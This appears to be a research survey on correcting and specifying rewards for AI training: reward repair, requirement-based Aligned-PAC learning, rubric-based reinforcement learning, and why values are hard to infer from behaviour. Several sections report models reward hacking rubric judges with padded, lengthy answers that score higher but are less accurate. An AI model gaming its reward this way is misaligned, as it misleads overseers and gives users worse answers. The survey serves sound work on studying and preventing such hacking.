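The methods described so far try to learn the reward function itself, but a developer who can write a rough one may only need to correct it where it goes wrong. For example, someone who rewards self-driving cars for their average speed, hoping to improve traffic flow, may find that the cars block the on-ramps to keep the motorway clear. The same reward could still work well in other situations.

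Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the hand-written reward and learn a correction:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

The correction $g$ starts at $0$, so the first policy is trained on the hand-written reward alone. A person then compares runs of this policy with runs of a reference policy, such as a simple set of rules or the developer's previous policy. The comparisons go into a data set, a neural network learns $g$ from it, and the cycle repeats with a policy trained on the corrected reward. Each round therefore collects feedback on the behaviour that the current reward encourages most, where overrated actions are most likely to appear.

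More than one correction to the hand-written reward can fit the comparisons. Suppose the reward gives 10 points to a run that blocks the ramps and 7 to a normal run, but the person prefers the normal run. Raising the normal run to 12 or lowering the other to 5 would put the normal run ahead by 2 points, so both corrections fit the comparison equally well under the Bradley–Terry model.

Raising the reward for the normal run and lowering the reward for the blocking run have different effects on behaviour that nobody has compared yet. Suppose a third way of driving gets 9 points. If the developer raises the normal run to 12, the next policy drives normally and never tries the third way. If the developer lowers the blocking run to 5, the next policy tries the third way, and a person can judge it.

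Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering the reward of the run that people rejected. Their loss function has one term that fits the preferences and two that limit the correction $g$. The first limiting term keeps $g$ near zero for both runs when the hand-written reward already ranked them correctly. The second keeps $g$ near zero for the preferred run when the ranking was wrong, so the correction falls mainly on the rejected run. The justification for this identifying restriction is that hand-written rewards usually fail by giving too many points to something bad. In case that is wrong, the weights of the two limiting terms shrink over the rounds, so the correction depends increasingly on the preferences.

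Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on benchmark tasks known for reward hacking. It matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer comparisons to reach a good policy. They also proved that, in small tasks where the total reward is a weighted sum of known features, a variant with extra exploration performs as well as an earlier method, up to a constant factor.

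The experiments generated the preferences with a formula that uses the true reward, so they didn't test what happens when people misjudge a run. A reviewer who can't see that an agent suppressed its error messages would rank that run too high in every round, and the correction would never lower it. The method is also meant to correct only the errors a policy has run into, not to recover the whole reward, and a policy in a new environment may run into other errors.

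### Many requirements instead of one score

A hand-written reward has to combine everything the developer cares about into one number. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that people find it much easier to write many specific requirements. They call their framework Aligned-PAC learning, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of how many examples a learner needs.

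A requirement consists of a loss $\ell$ that measures failure, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations in which to measure it, and a threshold $\tau$ for the highest acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit how far it departs from human driving on ordinary roads, and another might limit collisions in hazardous situations. The requirements come from a population $\mathcal{T}$, and the developer looks for a system $h$ with the smallest possible value of

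$$\mathbb{P}_{(\ell,\mathcal{D},\tau)\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(h,x)] > \tau\,\Big],$$

the probability of violating a requirement drawn at random.

Setting separate requirements for ordinary and hazardous situations prevents small improvements in common situations from hiding failures in rare ones. Suppose one driving situation in 10,000 is hazardous. A change that lowers the loss by 0.01 in ordinary situations and raises it by 1 in hazardous ones lowers the average loss by almost 0.01. With separate requirements, the improvement doesn't count if the car already meets the threshold for ordinary roads, and the car now fails the requirement for hazards.

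Developers usually test a system on examples they held back from training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose holding back whole requirements as well. The fifty image classifiers, for example, differed noticeably only when tested on something new, such as pixelated photographs. If a system meets requirements that were not used in its training, the developer has some evidence that training settled the open questions correctly, at least those that the population of requirements covers.

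To measure this, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how far the average loss on each requirement exceeds its threshold, square that excess, and average over requirements. Requirements that the system meets count as zero. The misalignment gap is this average for the whole population minus the same average for the training requirements. A system could fail both equally and still have a small gap, so the developer also needs a low average on the training requirements.

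Their first theorem gives a sample size for estimating the gap to within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, when all losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1. The developer draws $N$ new requirements from the population, makes another $N$ draws from the training requirements, and tests the system on $k$ fresh examples for each draw, where

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{8 \ln(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2} \right\rceil, \qquad k = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\epsilon} \right\rceil.$$

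For an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs 3,506 new requirements and 10 examples for each draw, which comes to $2 \times 3{,}506 \times 10 = 70{,}120$ examples over both samples.

The number of requirements has to be large because requirements differ, and testing one more thoroughly gives no information about the rest. The number of examples matters because a system that exactly meets a requirement will sometimes exceed the threshold by chance in a small sample, and results below the threshold don't offset this because they count as zero. Each of the two estimated averages therefore tends to be too high, by at most $1/(4k)$ with $k$ examples, or 0.025 with ten. These errors may not cancel when the developer subtracts one average from the other, so the estimated gap can be biased by up to that amount in either direction.

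An error of 0.1 is quite large on this scale. A system that meets all its training requirements has a gap of 0.1 if it fails a tenth of the requirements in the population as badly as possible. Halving the error takes 14,023 new requirements and about 561,000 examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a more elaborate estimator that needs four times as many examples when the error halves, rather than eight, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate. But with the sample sizes in their proof, it would need about 4 million examples for an error of 0.1. By my calculation, it needs fewer examples than the simpler estimator only when the permitted error is below about 0.0015.

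A developer who only wants a pass or fail result needs much less data. In another of their tests, the system passes if its average loss is within the threshold on every requirement sampled. With 60 requirements and 35 examples for each, a system that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 10 per cent of requirements has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. A good system can fail by chance, especially if it only just meets many of its requirements.

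These results apply to a finished system. If the developer changes the system after seeing the results, the next test needs new requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also propose a training method that repeatedly gives more weight to the requirements the system violates and combines the resulting models. The method guarantees success on the training requirements if some system can meet every requirement by some margin and ordinary training reliably finds a good model for each set of weights. It is still unknown how many training requirements a system needs before it also meets unseen ones.

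All the sample sizes depend on the assumption that the developer can draw requirements independently from a population that represents the intention. Nobody has a complete list of requirements for a goal such as helpfulness. A team that produces 3,506 requirements by rewording 50 ideas has far fewer than 3,506 independent draws. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate requirements, but warn that the agent might have the same blind spots as the system under test. If every requirement is met whenever the reviewer believes the task is done, an assistant that does the work and one that fakes it can both pass, however many requirements the developer draws.

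## Scoring answers by a list of criteria

A rubric splits the assessment of a single answer into many separate requirements. The developer lists what a good answer should and shouldn't contain, and a language model checks each item instead of judging the answer as a whole. The list is more detailed than a single score, but it may still leave some of what the developer wants unspecified. Four studies from 2026 tested rubrics by training models on them or by attacking them, and all four found answers that scored well but that other judges considered worse.

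### From criteria to a reward

Either people or language models write the criteria. Physicians wrote the ones in HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations. Training needs far more criteria, so developers often have language models write them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, for example, took its criteria from RubricHub, a machine-generated collection, and trained on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts.

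The judge receives the prompt, the answer and the whole list in one request. For each criterion it writes a short explanation and returns true or false, with true only if every part of the criterion holds. Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge returns true and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

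An answer therefore earns a criterion's weight by having a wanted property or by avoiding a fault.

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and the rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months needs urgent care | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take the temperature | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
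| Recommends fluids and light clothing | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives a medicine dose without asking the baby's weight | −3 | Yes | No | No |
| **Reward** | | **0.7** | **0.7** | **0.6** |

A and B get the same reward, although A gives a risky dose and B leaves out the advice about urgent care, so the reward doesn't show which fault is worse. Answer C is short and avoids both faults, but it scores lower than either. Most parents would probably be better off with C, so here the reward seems to be wrong rather than incomplete.

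The judge's separate marks distinguish all three answers, but adding them up loses that information. Skalse and colleagues showed that anything computed from a data source is at least as ambiguous as the source, and the sum is an example.

### Claimed gains over a single score

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) compared rubric training with training on a judge's overall rating of each answer. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which may favour a model trained to satisfy rubrics. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which doesn't use them.

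### Judges that misread criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained a 7-billion-parameter model using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the answers against the same criteria. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The stronger judge agreed with it on 92 per cent of the criteria in each field.

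Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to accept and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend.

These shares are hard to interpret on their own. Even a judge whose mistakes are random will sometimes wrongly accept a criterion for the first time. Once the model stops improving, real new successes become rare, so the share of mistaken ones can rise even if the model hasn't learned to exploit the judge. The HealthBench results are clearer. With the weak judge, the medical model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 in 200 steps, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the stronger judge, it reached 0.316 by step 450. A separate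 model, GPT-4.1, graded these answers, but the researchers had the resources for only one training run per judge.

They also sorted 53,447 mistaken credits by cause. In 36 per cent of them, the judge accepted a criterion with several parts when only some of the parts held. In 35 per cent it credited something the answer left unsaid, and in 29 per cent it accepted content that was related to the criterion but did not meet it. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, in nearly the same proportions.

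*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked scores from two judges throughout training. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about twenty times as much, both marked the model's answers to test questions from another source. For a model with 8 billion parameters, both scores on difficult medical questions rose at first. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising, to 72 per cent. In science, Sonnet's score fell by about 22 points from its peak of 67.5 per cent.

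A costly judge that was stricter by a fixed amount would produce a lower curve of the same shape, so a fixed bias can't explain why one curve fell as the other rose. But as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, a bias that changes with the model's style could. If the costly judge penalized headings, its scores would fall as the model used more of them. They therefore looked at the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. This makes a real decline much more likely.

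Their remedy is to remove a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step and score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. With about half the criteria removed, the costly judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent in science. Its peak score hardly changed in medicine and rose by about two points in science, and scores still declined after the peak.

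Removing criteria at random adds noise to the scores but no information about what the developer wants. Suppose each criterion is independently removed with probability one half. An answer that leads its group by 4 points on one criterion has an average lead of 2, and so does an answer that leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. The standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The noise may therefore slow the learning of single-criterion tricks more than the learning of general improvements, although Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition.

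Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria repeat the same requirement, independently removing each with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight. Removing similar criteria together gave better results at every model size.

### Faults that no criterion mentions

An accurate judge can still reward a poor answer if the rubric doesn't mention what is wrong with it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested this on the medical model trained with the stronger judge. The three panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they compared answers using the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 per cent when they compared them without the rubrics.

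The judges without rubrics also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness from 4.56 to 5.63, but lowered factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89.

The researchers suspect that the rubrics gave too much weight to what an answer should include. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90 per cent of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent went to those concerning errors or unwanted content. Listing facts that an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. The answers nearly tripled in length during training. This evidence is only a correlation, because the researchers did not train another model on rubrics with more penalties.

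The judges "without rubrics" were still instructed to rate five qualities, including conciseness and factual correctness, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The experiment therefore compared two sets of criteria, and the judges' set emphasised what the rubrics had neglected. A preference for shorter answers could explain part of the reversal, but it less easily explains the fall in factual correctness.

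### Adding up the marks

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the weighted sum. Each criterion adds a fixed amount to the score no matter how hard it is to satisfy, so a model can make up for a missed decision by satisfying easier criteria.

The researchers checked this before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases. On a scale of 0 to 100, mentioning a rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer while keeping its meaning changed the reward by about 1 point. A model could therefore raise its reward by deleting the key advice and mentioning a rubric item.

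They then trained models with 4 billion parameters and evaluated them on two measures from HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that weren't used in training, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

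One alternative is to group related criteria and award the group's weight only if all of them hold. In the fever example, we could group urgent care with avoiding the risky dose, for a weight of 6, and group the other two criteria for a weight of 4. Answers A and B then get 0.4 each, and C gets 0.6. This corrects the ranking of C, but A and B still tie. The result also depends on which criteria are grouped together, and the researchers left that decision to a language model.

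They compared grouping with several other changes. The table gives averages over three training runs:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from a judge who reads the criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
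| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum plus an appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Rewritten groups plus that criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

A failure clause names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. The appropriateness criterion requires an answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking.

Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, which supports the paper's explanation. But adding one criterion while keeping the sum recovered 8.2 points, so missing criteria and the way of combining marks both seem to matter. The test favoured the added criterion, which asks for nearly what the physicians' criteria check. Even with both changes, appropriateness remained 11 points below the untrained model's.

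Grouping changed the judge's task as well as the arithmetic, because the judge had to give one verdict on whether all the criteria in a group held instead of marking each separately. A judge that gives an overall score also has a different task, since it may take off points for faults that aren't on the list. Overall scoring did about as well as the rewritten groups, so at least in medicine, much of the benefit of a rubric may come from showing the judge the criteria, without adding up separate marks.

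In science, the unchanged criteria worked less well. Grouping them or having the judge give an overall score recovered at most 3.2 points of a loss of about 11. Grouping rewritten criteria recovered 7.5 points. Science criteria often ask for a whole derivation, and the researchers think long lists of them overburden the judge.

### Criteria that are themselves wrong

A judge can also read a criterion correctly and reward a false answer because the criterion is wrong. Qin and colleagues looked for such cases without training a model. They wrote 169 tasks, each with a set of documents and a question the documents can't settle, so the honest response is to say so. One task was to give the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents reported no trials of prevention.

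For each task, a language model wrote a rubric from the question and the documents. Claude Opus 5 then wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible on it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored that answer against an honest one. Opus 5 also checked the first answer against a prepared list of permitted and forbidden claims. A rubric counted as exploited if an answer that broke these rules scored at least as high as the honest one.

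In the ivermectin task, one rubric had a criterion that gave full marks to the answer 0.0 per cent, on the grounds that no trials meant no chance of prevention. The judge applied the rubric as written, giving 100 points to the answer that exploited this and 36 to the honest one.

On 150 tasks, the attack succeeded against 8 to 26 per cent of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. On 45 harder tasks, which Qin and colleagues selected because earlier rubrics had failed on them, it succeeded against 36 to 98 per cent. They then told three of the models to write rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence. The attack's success rates on the harder tasks fell from 36 to 22, from 42 to 36 and from 67 to 49 per cent, but only the last drop was larger than chance would easily explain.

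Rubrics based on the prepared lists never failed on the harder tasks. This shows that better rubrics are possible, though the same lists also defined what counted as a failure. Opus 5 read each rubric and looked for a weakness, whereas a model in ordinary training receives only rewards and might not find the same answers.

### Telling the explanations apart

These faults affect the ranking of answers in different ways, and a developer needs different tests to detect them:

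| Fault | Effect on the ranking | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No criterion mentions a problem | Answers that differ only in that problem tie | Add a criterion and keep the judge and formula |
| The judge accepts part of a requirement | A partial answer ties with a complete one | Have experts mark the same criteria |
| The judge credits something absent | A worse answer can win | Have experts mark the same criteria |
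| Easy criteria outweigh an important one | A worse answer can win | Combine the same marks by another formula |
| A criterion is false | A worse answer can win | Check the criterion against the evidence |

Two faults together can turn a tie into a wrong preference for the longer answer. The first is that no criterion mentions length, so two answers that satisfy the same criteria tie even if one is three times as long. The second is that a weighted sum rewards an answer for each extra item it mentions from the list. A longer answer can mention more items, so the model gains by writing more. A developer could prevent this by penalising length or by making the extra items worth less, so a successful remedy doesn't show which fault was the cause.

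In the formula test, the judge must mark every criterion separately, and a program then calculates both the sum and the grouped reward from those marks. This would separate the effect of the arithmetic from that of the judge's task. To see how the causes interact, researchers could train models with each combination of two judges, two sets of criteria and two formulas. Each of the eight set-ups would need several runs, and people would have to compare the final answers without knowing which model wrote them. None of the four studies did this.

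### Can a stronger judge stand in for the truth?

All four studies rely on language models to decide which answers are really better. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared its judges with medical experts on about 3,200 marks. On an agreement scale where 100 is perfect, the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the stronger training judge 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. In science, too, the stronger training judge agreed with the experts about as closely as the panel did. The comparison supports the claim that the weak judge made more mistakes, but it gives little reason to trust the panel over the stronger judge when they disagreed. The answers used in the comparison also came from older GPT-4 models, not from models that had learned to satisfy a rubric.

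In the experiments on unanswerable questions, the measured success rate of attacks on the rubrics depended heavily on the verifier, the model that checked for forbidden claims. Qin and colleagues changed only the verifier and kept the 45 rubrics, the attacks and the scores fixed. The success rate was 33 per cent with Claude Opus 5, 67 per cent with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two verifiers also flagged all 15 attacks that Opus 5 counted as successful, so the evidence that some rubrics fail is stronger than the evidence for how many do. But all three verifiers used the same prepared lists of forbidden claims, so an error in a list could affect all three results.

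DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, agreed with physicians' marks almost as well as the physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). On criteria about complex responses, the figures were 0.45 and 0.57.

The researchers also had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna compare whole answers without a rubric. In medicine, both usually preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum. In science, among the pairs where each judge had a consistent preference, DeepSeek chose the untrained model 1 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 90 per cent. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges disagreed on whether the extra material was worth the length. A more capable judge couldn't settle this without information about what the reader wants.

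## Objectives that only human judgement can check

When two capable judges disagreed about whether longer science answers were better, there was no other instrument to check them against. Hydrologists whose flow and evaporation data conflicted could at least compare a satellite's estimates with measurements from towers on the ground. A physical quantity such as water has several separate advantages, but some objectives that aren't physical have all of them too, so being physical doesn't by itself explain the difference.

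### What a physical measurement offers

A river's flow rate doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and measuring it barely changes it. Researchers can also use a second instrument that fails for different reasons. Physical laws rule out some parameter settings in advance, since a river can't carry away more water than rain and storage supply.

We can look for the same four advantages elsewhere:

| Objective | Fact independent of the judges | Second instrument | Laws that exclude settings | Unchanged by measuring |
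|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting river flow | Yes | Another gauge or method | Conservation of water | Practically |
| Proving a stated theorem | Yes | A separately written checker | Rules of logic | Yes |
| Code that meets a specification | Yes | New tests, or a second program | The specification and the language's rules | Yes |
| Answer quality | Only for factual claims and later results | Only for the same things | Few | Not always |
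| Fairness | For error rates, but not for which ones matter | For error rates | Some definitions exclude each other | Not always |
| Moral value | Disputed | None that people agree on | Consistency at most | Not always |

A formal proof isn't a physical quantity, yet it has all four advantages. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call mathematics an exceptional case for this reason. If the theorem is precisely stated and the checker never accepts an invalid proof, passing the check is the same as reaching the goal. The important feature is therefore an independent check, meaning a way to test a result without relying on the judgement that produced the signal. People still have to translate the theorem they care about into formal language, and if they formalise the wrong theorem, the checker will still accept a valid proof of it.

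Code is a little harder to check, because even a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and tests cover only a few of them. But if the specification is clear, anyone who finds an input on which the program fails can show it to others, whereas someone who finds an unhelpful answer may have to persuade them that it is unhelpful.

Measuring a physical quantity accurately doesn't make it the right objective either. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use height as an example. The average of many unbiased ruler readings approaches a person's standing height, but this is the wrong height for designing a kitchen if the person uses a wheelchair. Boge, in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, makes a similar point about AlphaFold2, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Researchers can check its predictions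 against measured structures, but scientists still had to decide that prediction was the goal. Its loss function rewards accurate shapes but not explanations of how a protein folds, which some biologists also wanted.

### Why more data may not be enough

Most of the evidence about helpfulness, fairness and moral value is what people do and say. There is an argument that no amount of this evidence can settle the objective, because behaviour doesn't separate people's values from their errors of reasoning, people differ, and asking for a judgement partly forms it. If all three premises are true, several objectives will still fit every possible comparison and rating, and the developer must choose between them using an assumption that isn't in the data.

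### Values and errors of reasoning

Suppose a man smokes after every meal. An assistant could buy him cigarettes, hide them or do nothing. Which would help depends on whether he smokes because he values it or because he wants to stop but fails to.

Methods that learn rewards from behaviour usually assume a particular link between values and choices, for example that experts make mistakes according to a known formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They call the link a planner. A planner $p$ takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the observed policy $\dot\pi$ if

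$$p(R) = \dot\pi.$$

They also assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so that watching for longer can't help.

Every reward function is then compatible with the behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces exactly that behaviour. Three compatible pairs are especially easy to build. For the smoker they look like this:

| Reward for smoking | Reward for not smoking | How he chooses | Predicted behaviour |
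|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Smokes |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Smokes |
| 0 | 0 | Smokes after meals whatever the rewards are | Smokes |

An assistant that accepted the top row would supply cigarettes, and one that accepted the middle row would take them away. The bottom row gives no reason to do either. A developer can sometimes remove potential shaping by watching an expert in another environment, but that doesn't work here because each pair already predicts the man's behaviour in every environment.

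Caution can reduce an assistant's worst-case regret only so far. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, its regret under some compatible reward function is at least half of the largest possible regret. If one option earns 1 point and the other −1, and the assistant doesn't know which is which, picking either could earn 2 points less than the better option. Tossing a coin earns 1 point less on average, and no strategy does better in the worst case.

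Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann show why this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Such a program can be used to compute the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. Each pair in the table needs only that description and a few extra lines, so all three are about as short as a compatible pair can be.

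A realistic account of the man would probably be longer, because it would have to include how strong his habit is, how much he cares about his health in twenty years and when he would call his own choice a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and biases must include the size of such effects, which the policy alone doesn't determine.

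We can't even use simplicity to tell the realistic account from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward in that account and add a step to the planner that reverses it back, the program grows by a few characters and predicts the same behaviour, but in this version the man wants the opposite of everything he wanted in the original.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about the three pairs and the reversed one for any programming language that can express the constructions briefly. They only conjecture that realistic accounts are longer, citing evidence about how complicated human bias is. Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length doesn't seem to solve the problem, since they can build similar pairs that also run quickly.

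One objection is that people work out what others want every day. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and infer that people share "normative assumptions", ideas about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which nobody could have derived from behaviour alone. They hope that a few such assumptions will be enough. For example, assuming that people don't systematically pick what they consider worst rules out the middle row of the table.

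*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a more general assumption called resource rationality. People have limited time, attention and computing power, and many of their apparent errors come from using these sensibly. A habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning. Under this assumption, the man is very unlikely to be always choosing the worst option, because sensible ways of saving effort would not lead to that. The assumption also gives more weight to decisions people make after longer thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it may avoid the problem found by Armstrong and Mindermann, who had considered earlier versions of the idea and doubted that anyone could make it work in practice.

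The assumption does seem to rule out the absurd explanations, but it can leave an observer unable to choose between ordinary ones. This is a normal identification problem, and far preferable to the original one. Suppose the man smokes whenever the value he puts on a cigarette plus the effort of resisting it is above zero. A value of 1 and an effort of 1 total 2, as do a value of −1 and an effort of 3. He smokes in both cases, but the cigarette makes him worse off only in the second. The observer could tell the cases apart on days when resisting is easier, if they knew how much easier.

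Another way to identify what a person wants is to look at how they decide. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and be relying on the odds, which favour her, or she may want Bob to win and take his confidence as a sign that he holds the one hand that beats hers. If her mind were a readable program, we could see whether she based her decision on the cards or on Bob's manner. But we would have to know that the part labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability, and nobody can yet read a human brain this way.

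### People who differ

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, answer A then leads by

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.405 \text{ points}.$$

If people choose answer A over answer B in 60 per cent of comparisons, everyone may slightly prefer A and pick it six times in ten, or 60 per cent of people may always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. With one judgement per person, a reward model gets the same data in both cases and learns to score A 0.405 higher than B. An assistant that always gives answer A suits everyone, on balance, in the first case, but in the second it gives 40 per cent of people the answer they like less.

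Asking everyone twice would help the developer tell the two populations apart. If each person's answers are independent, people in the noisy population give the same answer both times only 52 per cent of the time, while people in the divided population always do.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) treat both cases as examples of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgement but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the annotator's identity, a momentary error or the instructions the annotator was following. They prove that if annotators compare randomly chosen pairs, standard training with unlimited data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating another one.

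Their main illustration is an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose high-income students are 80 per cent of users and lose 1 point from reading about it, while the others gain 20. Including the information is then worth

$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 20 = 3.2$$

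points on average. If the others gain only 3 points, it is worth −0.2. But the comparisons are identical in the two cases, with 80 per cent against the information, so no method that uses only comparisons can be right about the average in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result: for any such method, there is some population whose average preferences it ranks incorrectly, even with unlimited data.

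When hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer, standard training usually still ranks the answers by their average value. Problems arise when some answers matter much more to some people than to others.

They propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer, so that developers can treat a wide distribution as a sign of hidden context. They tested this on a data set in which some annotators had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. With one version of the method, differences between answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness data alone, and 77 per cent when it was trained on the harmlessness data alone. The figure fell to 53 per cent when the model was trained on both, even though it was given no information about the two sets of instructions annotators had followed.

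They also used prompts that try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25.1 per cent of these prompts. Another version of their method did so for 32.1 per cent when it judged answers by their average scores, but for 13.4 per cent when it judged each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its score distribution. With the second way of judging, accuracy on helpfulness was only 2 points lower than the standard model's. A wide distribution can still come from either noise or disagreement, since both can produce the same comparisons.

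A developer could record who gave each judgement and ask for numerical scores as well. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a model fitted to numerical utilities would recover the average. But this assumes that 20 points from one student mean the same as 20 from another, and students who know how the average works have a reason to exaggerate. Even with a complete description of the disagreement, the developer would still have to decide what to do about it, including whether to use the average. Averaging protects a minority with a lot to lose, but it also gives extra influence to people with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

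### Judgements formed by the asking

People often have no ready-made preference for an annotator's form to record. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on psychological research to argue that people construct preferences when they need them, from their reasons and values. Sometimes they can't construct one. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good. If the form has two buttons, the person will still press one, and the reward model will learn a preference the person didn't have.

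Small changes in how somebody asks a question can also change the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study by Schuman and Ludwig in which the order of the questions affected what people said about their values. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) mention a different gap in the PRISM data, between the preferences people stated in a survey and their preferences in later conversations with language models.

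Suppose 70 per cent of people approve of an answer when one question is asked first, and 50 per cent when another is. With 10,000 people in each group, the standard errors are about half a percentage point, so the developer knows both figures precisely, but neither is more correct. The developer could randomise the order and report 60 per cent, but that figure is well defined only because the developer chose to define approval as the average over both orders.

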